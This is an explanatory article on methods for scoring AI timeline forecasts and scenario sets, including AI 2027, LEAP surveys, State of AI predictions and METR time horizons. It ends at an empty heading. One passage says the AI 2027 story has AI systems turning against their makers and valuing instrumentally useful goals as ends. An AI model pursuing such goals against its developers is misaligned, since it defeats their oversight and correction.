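# How to score AI timeline forecasts and scenario sets for accuracy

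## What AI timeline forecasts look like and what it means to score them

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence systems will reach some level of capability. That level may be modest, such as a given score on a mathematics test, or it may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers, writers and companies have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and some governments and investors now plan around them. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using rules clear enough that two people applying them would roughly agree on the result.

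### Five ways to publish a timeline

The simplest forecast is a single date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", meaning that a judge who converses with it by text won't be able to tell it from a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give this as an example of a prediction that anyone can check as worded. But a date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), one person may "predict" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while another "predicts" the year by which it is almost certain.

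A median with a range removes that ambiguity. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Some forecasters go further and publish a full probability distribution, a curve that assigns a probability to every period of time. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does this regularly. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives curves for the arrival of an AI that automates coding. Daniel Kokotajlo put a 10% probability on arrival by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030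 and October 2070. Their medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are about forty years apart, so an evaluator who recorded only the medians would miss most of the disagreement.

A forecast can also be a detailed story. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. It narrates AI progress from 2025 through 2027 and includes enough numbers that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, could later estimate that actual progress was at about 65% of the pace they had described. The date in a story need not be its author's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely year. The median can be later than the most likely year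 because a forecaster who allows for long delays spreads a lot of probability thinly over later years, which makes the median later without changing the most likely year.

Finally, a publisher may offer a scenario set, which describes several alternative futures, often without presenting any one as the main expectation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, comes close to this form. It sorts the views in the field into three archetypes and endorses no single forecast or scenario. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff checked and revised it. The report compares its approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how probable it is. This makes sense for planning, but an evaluator has no probability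 to score.

### Milestones, indicators and the terms of scoring

Forecasters predict the dates of milestones and the future values of indicators. A milestone is a defined event, such as the coding milestone above, which the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An indicator is a quantity measured over time, such as a company's annual revenue.

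Many indicators come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. An important indicator in timeline forecasting is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates for leading AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the system works on it. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

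Indicators move every month, while milestones happen once, if at all. Using an indicator to gauge progress toward a milestone requires an assumption about how the two are related. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

A handful of further terms recur wherever people score forecasts.

*Resolution* is the ruling on what happened, under stated criteria. The criteria can matter more than the forecasting. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires that businesses deploy the machines, was 2116. An evaluator who resolves one question with the other's criteria introduces an error of up to 69 years.

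A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy occur. Nobody can check calibration on one event, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either result.

A *baseline forecast* is a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". If a benchmark score has risen every quarter for three years, predicting that it will rise again shows little skill.

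*Censoring* happens when the evaluation date comes before the event. When a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least until the trial's last day. An evaluator in late 2026 is in the same position with Alexander's AGI forecast. AI that can do 90% of knowledge work has not arrived, so the evaluator knows only that its date is later than now. This counts slightly against anyone who put heavy probability on 2025 or 2026, but it cannot separate a forecaster who said 2034 from one who said 2060.

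### Why forecasts of human-level AI have no scores yet

Censoring affects every forecast of human-level AI because the event has not occurred. No such forecast can yet have been right, and only those whose dates have passed can have been wrong. A forecast that is too early is shown to be wrong when its date passes, but one that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until the event occurs. A list of failed predictions compiled today will therefore contain only predictions that were too early, whether or not forecasters in general tend to expect AI too soon. Even the arrival of human-level AI would give each forecaster only one outcome, which is far too few to assess calibration.

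In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala assessed the AI predictions made up to then. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 statements about the future of AI dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one date for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the 50% year if the predictor gave the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and he made judgement calls on phrases like "within thirty years". The resulting dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular theory that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the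 predictor's expected lifespan.

Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and those 15 had covered about as long a period as the ones still open. Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a sign that newer predictors might be repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts interprets it more cautiously, as weak evidence that new information had not changed predictions much. It also points out that when predictions contradict one another, most of them must be wrong, but their overall distribution may still be informative.

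The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer, so Kurzweil and several others were counted in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the data by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He warned that the data were very sparse. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader case against expert timelines still holds, because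 experts still disagreed widely and many past predictions had still failed. That seems right, though neither fact is an accuracy score.

Sarma and colleagues list the continuing lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field in 2026. Evaluators can assess the partial predictions that forecasters make along the way, as Armstrong and Sotala already recommended. These predictions might concern a benchmark score by next June, a company's revenue by the end of the year, or a nearer milestone such as automated coding. It is an open question whether skill at these predictions carries over to forecasting the distant event.

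### Four reasons a forecast can miss

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 voters and forecasts that a candidate will win 52% of the vote, but she gets 48%. At least four things could have gone wrong.

The pollster may, by chance, have called an unrepresentative group of voters. With 1,000 random interviews, chance alone can shift the result by about three points either way. This is *sampling error*, and more interviews reduce it. Or the poll may have been accurate that day, but a bad week for the candidate had moved some voters who would have returned a week later. Such real but short-lived movement is *process noise*.

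Perhaps, instead, her supporters were more willing to answer the phone. This is *measurement bias*, and increasing the number of interviews from one thousand to ten thousand would not reduce it. Or the pollster may have weighted the answers assuming that young people would vote at the same rate as last time, but they stayed at home. In that case the interviews were fine, but the pollster relied on a *flawed assumption* to turn them into a forecast.

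All four have counterparts in AI forecasting. Because of sampling error, a system that can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind will often score seven percentage points above or below that on a set of fifty. Process noise comes from the uneven timing of model releases. Sarma and colleagues count four major new models from four companies in the 25 days between 17 November and 11 December 2025, so a forecaster whose deadline fell in mid-November could look noticeably worse than one whose deadline fell a month later.

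Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers can be biased in either direction. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues also cite an internal survey at Anthropic in which staff reported an average speedup of four times, which they suspect is an overestimate. Recruiting more participants in the same way would not correct either estimate.

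One assumption that may be flawed is the link between time horizons and automated coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% time horizon that Automated Coder requires from three years to one. If one year is correct, a forecast built on three years would have come out too late however precisely METR measured the horizons. An evaluator usually sees only the size of the miss, and can't tell from a four-point miss which of these causes produced it.

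### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts illustrate why someone should score timeline forecasts. After *AI 2027* appeared, the group first lengthened its timelines. In November 2025, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* took the change as confirmation that AGI would not come in 2027. Two months later, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, on the Croatian news site tportal, relayed a *Guardian* story that the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

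Forecasts then moved earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland's previous forecast was about 2030, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi.

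| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2025–26 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | Lifland and colleagues; thezvi |
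| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

Kokotajlo's April date of "mid-2028" was for automating coding, while his November date of "2027" is for automating research as a whole, which requires more. The gap of about a year between them therefore doesn't measure how much his timeline changed. Only rows with the same milestone can be compared fairly. On the research milestone, Kokotajlo's date moved by a year or more and Lifland's by about three years.

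These revisions don't show that any earlier forecast was wrong, because a revision is itself a forecast. Marcus treated the longer timelines of 2025 as if they had settled the question, and treating the shorter timelines of 2026 as a vindication of *AI 2027* would be the same mistake. Thezvi, who agrees with the direction of the November update, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

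The evidence that prompted the update is a partial exception, because it bears on something the group's model had already forecast. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of the key findings are not public, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

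## Working out what a published scenario claims

The AI Futures Project could tell how surprising METR's findings about Anthropic were because its model had already estimated the probability of such a speedup. Many timeline claims give no probability. Anthropic has predicted AGI, or something close to it, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company attaches to this, since only some of its statements, such as those with the words "we expect", sound like more than 50%. The post's author thinks the prediction will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If so, a forecast of 20% will score well and one of 80% badly, but nobody knows which is closer to Anthropic's.

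Before grading a claim, an evaluator has to write it out in full, including the event, date, probability and any conditions.

### The most likely year, the median and the mean

A single year in a forecast can stand for several different things. Suppose that a forecaster in late 2026 spreads her probability for some milestone like this:

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
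|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031–2040 | 24% (2.4% a year) | 80% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% (1% a year) | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year, or mode, is 2027. Her median is 2030, the year in which her cumulative probability passes 50%. Her mean, the probability-weighted average of all the years, is about 2034. All three describe the same beliefs. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027, so if that year passes without it, that is only weak evidence against her forecast.

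The mean is the least useful of the three for timelines because remote possibilities dominate it. If she moved her last 20% from 2041–2060 to 2061–2160, her mode and median would not change, but her mean would jump to 2046. If she gave any probability to "never", she would have no finite mean.

Forecasters who use computer models sometimes publish a fourth number, the date the model gives when every input is at its median value. That date can differ a lot from the median of the model's results. Suppose a milestone requires two consecutive steps, and each takes one year with 60% probability and five years with 40%. The median for each step is one year, so a run on median inputs gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median total is six years.

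### Which of these was 2027?

Much of the argument about the accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on what the year in its title meant. That changed while the team was writing, as Lifland explains in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's median for AGI. From February 2025 it was only his most likely year. Lifland's own median was 2031 when the story came out in April 2025. The group also published two versions of a timelines model alongside the story, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly earlier milestone. Lifland put that milestone at 2030, partly because he allowed for the model being wrong.

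In the same post, Lifland writes that the group was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. He wrote this after the group's timelines had lengthened, but the claim holds up, because Kokotajlo had publicly announced a 2028 median two months before *AI 2027* appeared. Lifland concedes that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently. The group has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the story's foreword, so an evaluator should grade a copy saved in April 2025.

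The post responds to newspaper stories from around the turn of the year. According to Lifland, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* all compared the old most likely year with the result of the group's new model on median inputs. The papers presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, but the inputs were Lifland's, which the group's website displayed by default. A reader who compared the stories' 2034 date for superintelligence with the 2027 in the scenario's title would see a delay of seven years. AI Futures Project compares the old and new medians for AGI, which moved later by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo (from 2028 to December 2030) and three and a half for Lifland (from 2031 to January 2035).

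Marcus made a similar leap in November 2025, when he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which puts the odds of AGI this decade close to even. Marcus had a better complaint when *AI 2027* came out. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that the future was vastly more likely to depart from the story than to follow it. That is true of every detailed story. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true.

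The authors agree with him about the details. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explained that they tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as timelines, whether AI systems would turn against their makers, and how involved governments would get. They then added details that they knew were individually unlikely. In the story, for example, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

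An evaluator can ask how fast events have moved compared with the story in *AI 2027*, or can score the probability distributions its authors held at the time. "Did *AI 2027* come true?" is a poor question because marking each detail right or wrong treats it as a confident prediction and penalises the authors for being specific.

### Sets whose publishers name no favourite

A scenario set may have no central date or story. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published one in February 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gives some numbers for each. If progress stalls, AI systems in mid-2030 succeed half the time at software tasks of about four hours, roughly double the length used as the 2025 level. If progress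 continues, that task length keeps doubling about every seven months. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Hobbs and colleagues call the four scenarios plausible futures and "not predictions", and they assign no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great. The scenarios do not cover every possibility, and one can follow another, for instance if AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then reaches a plateau. Late in the paper, however, they come close to giving a central case when they report that the experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 to be in line with slowing or continuing progress, although all of those experts thought a wide range was plausible.

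A notice on OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* credits the paper with contributing "empirical foresight" to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of AI risks by scientists from many countries. That report's writing team in turn gave Hobbs and colleagues comments and ideas, and Hobbs and colleagues interviewed its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as one of their nine experts. If the two documents describe a similar range of futures, an evaluator should not count them as two independent judgements.

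*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures: two in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. The office put estimates of likelihood "outside the scope" of its work. It argues that scenarios are meant for conditions in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities does not remove that kind of uncertainty. It also expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios.

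The British document still contains some forecasts. Its key findings include unqualified statements that an evaluator can grade, such as that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that the market for the most advanced AI is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030. The range of scenarios also implies a claim, since progress doesn't stop altogether in any of the five. If AI systems had stopped improving on the day of publication, the OECD's set would have included that outcome, but the British set would not.

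### The LEAP panel and a question about votes

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asks for numbers in its regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, known as LEAP. An early survey described three versions of the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate one lies in between. The survey asked which version would match reality best, so the three cover every outcome, and a future with even less progress than the slow version still counts as slow.

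The institute announced the results as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers objected that the survey question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

Two people asked what share of a panel will call progress rapid can both answer 20% while holding very different beliefs. One is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to.

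The relation can be written down. Let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that she expects to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share that she expects to vote "rapid" if it isn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, under which her best answer is the average vote share she expects:

answer = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An answer of 23% equals *p* only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. It implies a probability of rapid progress of about 16% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, and about 33% if *a* is 70% and *b* is zero.

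The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. It maintained that the problem had no large effect on its main findings, but by early December 2025 it had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers, because at least one respondent admitted giving his own probability for the scenario, and nobody knows how many others did the same. In 2030 an evaluator can compare the 23% with the actual vote, but the result will show how well experts predicted their colleagues' verdict, which is a different skill from predicting AI.

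### Whose weights?

To score a scenario set as a probability forecast, an evaluator needs a weight for each scenario, and who supplies those weights matters a great deal.

Weights from the authors themselves are the best kind, because they let the evaluator say whether the authors were right, but they are rare. The nearest example in this field is a set of weights on methods. In August 2026, Lifland and two colleagues each weighted three methods of predicting automated coding, based on time horizons, AI's speedup of programmers and company revenue, and combined them into one forecast. Authors have to publish such weights before the outcome is known. When Lifland gave his 10% or 20% on the podcast, more than a year after publication, he said he had forgotten the exact figure.

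A panel can also supply weights for scenarios that somebody else wrote. The score then reflects on the panel, not on whoever wrote the scenarios. The panel's average can hide disagreement among its members. Across all LEAP questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 23% could come from a panel whose members all say 23%, or from one in which a quarter think the outcome is nearly certain and the rest think it very unlikely. Scoring each panelist separately avoids this problem.

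If nobody has given the scenarios weights, treating them all as equally likely makes the result depend on how the publisher divided up the future. Equal weights on the five British scenarios give AI take-off a 20% chance, but equal weights on the three trajectories into which the officials group them give it 33%. Publishers also choose scenarios for variety. For its first set, the Government Office for Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, cut these to 13 and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* likewise chose its five partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points". Selecting for variety gives unusual futures a larger share of the set than their probability justifies. In the OECD's case, equal weights would put half the probability on stalling and accelerating progress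 combined, although the consulted experts leaned towards the two scenarios in the middle. An evaluator can still use equal weights as a neutral point of comparison, as long as nobody presents the score as a grade for the publisher.

The remaining option is to treat the set as an unweighted range, which lets the evaluator say only whether the outcome fell inside it. For the OECD's set this is a very easy test, because the range extends from today's capabilities to systems that broadly surpass humans. Individual numbers within a scenario allow a stricter test. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate that by February 2026 AI systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. The OECD paper, published that same month using evidence up to October 2025, gives four hours for 2030 if progress stalls, so its lowest scenario was already out of date on that indicator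 when it was published.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else is true. Sarma and colleagues want more of them because an unconditional probability does not show officials how their choices would change the outcome. LEAP's scenarios often serve as the conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid.

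A conditional forecast can't be scored directly if its condition isn't met. For example, if progress up to 2030 is moderate, economic growth in 2050 won't directly show how good that one-in-ten estimate was.

The AI Futures Project's timelines also have a condition, but it was stated late. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In January, the AI Futures Project had described the same kind of forecast as being about "what will happen in the world". It is fairest to score each forecast by its wording at publication, so the January dates should be scored regardless of what causes a delay, and the August dates only if nobody slows development down.

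At least one AI developer did slow down almost at once. Two days after Lifland and colleagues published on 16 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models more broadly and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

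Reading the condition literally is too strict. It would mean that the condition failed within days and that nobody can ever score the August forecast, but Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for Automated Coder are more than three years apart, and a two-week pause hardly matters on that scale. An open-ended pause might matter, but even then, a pause at one company may change little if a close rival carries on, because the milestone depends on whichever company is in the lead.

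Making a forecast conditional on there being no pauses also protects people who forecast early dates much more than people who forecast late ones. If Automated Coder arrives in October 2027 despite pauses, it would presumably have arrived at least as soon without them, so a forecaster who had called such an early date very unlikely did badly, whether or not the condition held. But if it hasn't arrived by 2030, either the pauses delayed it or the forecast was too early, and the evaluator may be unable to tell which. Forecasters could reduce this protection by stating in advance how long a delay would void the forecast, and by publishing a second date that allows for slowdowns.

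The scenario sets treat deliberate pauses in AI development differently. Hobbs and colleagues list policies that hold back development among the ways progress could stall, so their set covers a slowdown by choice. The British officials exclude only intervention by their own government, so their scenarios would still apply after a pause in San Francisco but not after a British law that restricted AI training.

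## Choosing the predictions to grade and deciding what happened

A document as long as *AI 2027* contains dozens of gradable statements, and a grader who already knows what happened can get almost any result by choosing which ones to grade. If forty predictions are checkable and twenty came true, an admirer can pick ten and report nine hits, and a critic can pick another ten and report nine misses, without either of them misjudging a prediction. Honest graders can skew the selection without noticing, because the most striking successes and failures come to mind first.

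### Fixing the list and choosing the graders

The evaluator should list the predictions before looking up any outcomes, using a rule that someone else could apply, such as "every statement with a number and a date before July 2026". Statements that satisfy the rule but turn out too vague to grade should stay on the list, marked as ungradable, because dropping them would hide how much of the document nobody can check. If the document is well known, the evaluator usually already knows roughly what came true, so it is better to have someone who doesn't follow the subject compile the list from an archived copy.

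The selection of predictions may be biased before grading begins. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor grades twelve predictions about 2025 and rates ten of them false, mostly false or likely false. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic about AI progress. But Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and notes that people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. Her results are therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general.

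A verdict can depend heavily on the grader. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor ruled this false "in the relevant sense" because she does not consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Her reading is reasonable, but she chose it after the deadline, and a grader who counted lines could have reached a different verdict.

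Forecasters who grade their own predictions may give themselves credit for what they meant rather than what they wrote. Ideally, two people with no stake in the result grade every item independently, using only the written criteria. If they disagree about an item, its wording is probably ambiguous, and the evaluator should publish both verdicts.

### What a hit rate leaves out

To avoid choosing its list after the fact, the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The following edition grades them with a short justification and never changes the original wording. The report counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

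| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All, 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The team grades a prediction as a partial when it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or involved the wrong company. How much credit a partial gets determines whether the team did worse with its 2025 predictions than with its 2024 ones. The team advises readers to be suspicious of partials because it grades its own predictions. Splitting predictions in advance would remove most of the need for partials. For example, a prediction that a named company will spend $1 billion on training one model can become two predictions, one that somebody will do so and one that this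 company will.

Even with no partials, a hit rate would not measure accuracy, because the team did not say how likely it thought each prediction was. If it gave every prediction an 80% chance, it should have expected about 55 hits, and getting 33 would show serious overconfidence. If it gave each one 30%, it should have expected about 21, and 33 would mean it was too cautious. The team rightly says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since many of its predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. But nobody can say how unusual the events were without probabilities from the time, because estimates made today would be biased by knowing what happened.

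A hit-or-miss verdict also doesn't show how far off a prediction was. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The verdict was correct because the deadline had passed, but an evaluator should also record that the event happened about three years late, because getting the date wrong is a different failure from predicting something that never happens.

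### A scorecard with most of its claims open

One-year deadlines let the State of AI team grade every prediction, but the results are little help in judging the long-range claims that people care about most. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, a grader reviewed eight of its main predictions and rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

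Reporting this as three successes out of four would be a mistake, because a trend that is on track in 2026 can still depart from the forecast before the predicted date. The grader also left two claims out of the table. One was about AI companies' revenue, which was well behind Aschenbrenner's figures, and the other was that people would experience the new models as a shocking leap. Counting both as misses would make the score three out of six.

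Even the one firm verdict is open to dispute. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. The grader estimated that the best open models were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones, but a reader replied that they were much further behind. The grader also conceded that the claim could mean only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which they had.

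Like this scorecard's grader, other evaluators should state in advance what evidence would change a verdict. For example, the verdict on open models goes back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. For a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, the number of open claims is the main result, and a hit rate would be misleading.

### When the measuring instrument changes

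A precise prediction can still be hard to resolve after its deadline if the test has changed in the meantime. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data an evaluator would rely on, as of 12 August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, which he describes as a sample and not a full list of releases, 43 have an estimate of the computing power used to train them and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

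None of the 35 systems that anyone can download has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. An evaluator can check a claim about how fast time horizons grow with training compute on only seven systems, none of them from 2026.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. Sixteen sources appear at least once, but their shares are so unequal that the effective number of sources is below two. If METR's tasks make AI look better or worse than it is, most rulings that use this record will be wrong in the same direction. Costa thinks the field needs other long-running programmes to compare with METR's, though he doesn't criticise METR for the imbalance.

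METR itself changed instruments when it replaced its original set of tasks with a new one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Seven systems have results on both, and Costa used them to estimate how the two scales are related:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

With base-2 logarithms, an increase of one means a doubling. If β is 1, switching to the new tasks multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor, so an evaluator can convert an old forecast with one multiplication. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a horizon that doubles on the old scale grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

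Suppose both sets of tasks give today's best system a horizon of one hour. A forecaster using the old scale expects the horizon to double every six months, so she predicts 16 hours in two years' time. If she is right, the four doublings on the old scale become 4 × 1.206 = 4.8 doublings on the new one, or about 28 hours. An evaluator who compares 28 with 16 will wrongly conclude that she was much too cautious. Her growth rate also needs converting, because doubling every six months on the old scale means doubling about every five months on the new one. Below one hour, the new scale gives shorter horizons than the old one, so 30 minutes becomes about 26.

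The conversion is uncertain. Across Costa's confidence interval for the slope, the 28 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 47. Leaving out any one of the seven systems gives a slope between 1.13 and 1.28, and nobody knows whether the same line holds for horizons much longer than those of the seven systems. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems with results on both scales to reliably detect a slope 10% away from 1.

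The answer can also depend on which scale the analyst uses for the scores. Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With the same six systems, he got a slope of 0.98 on the logit scale, which is designed for percentages, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The cleanest solution is to run new systems on the old tasks too, though this stops working once the systems can solve nearly all of those tasks. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish the ruling both with and without the conversion.

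### Corrected problems and a deleted category

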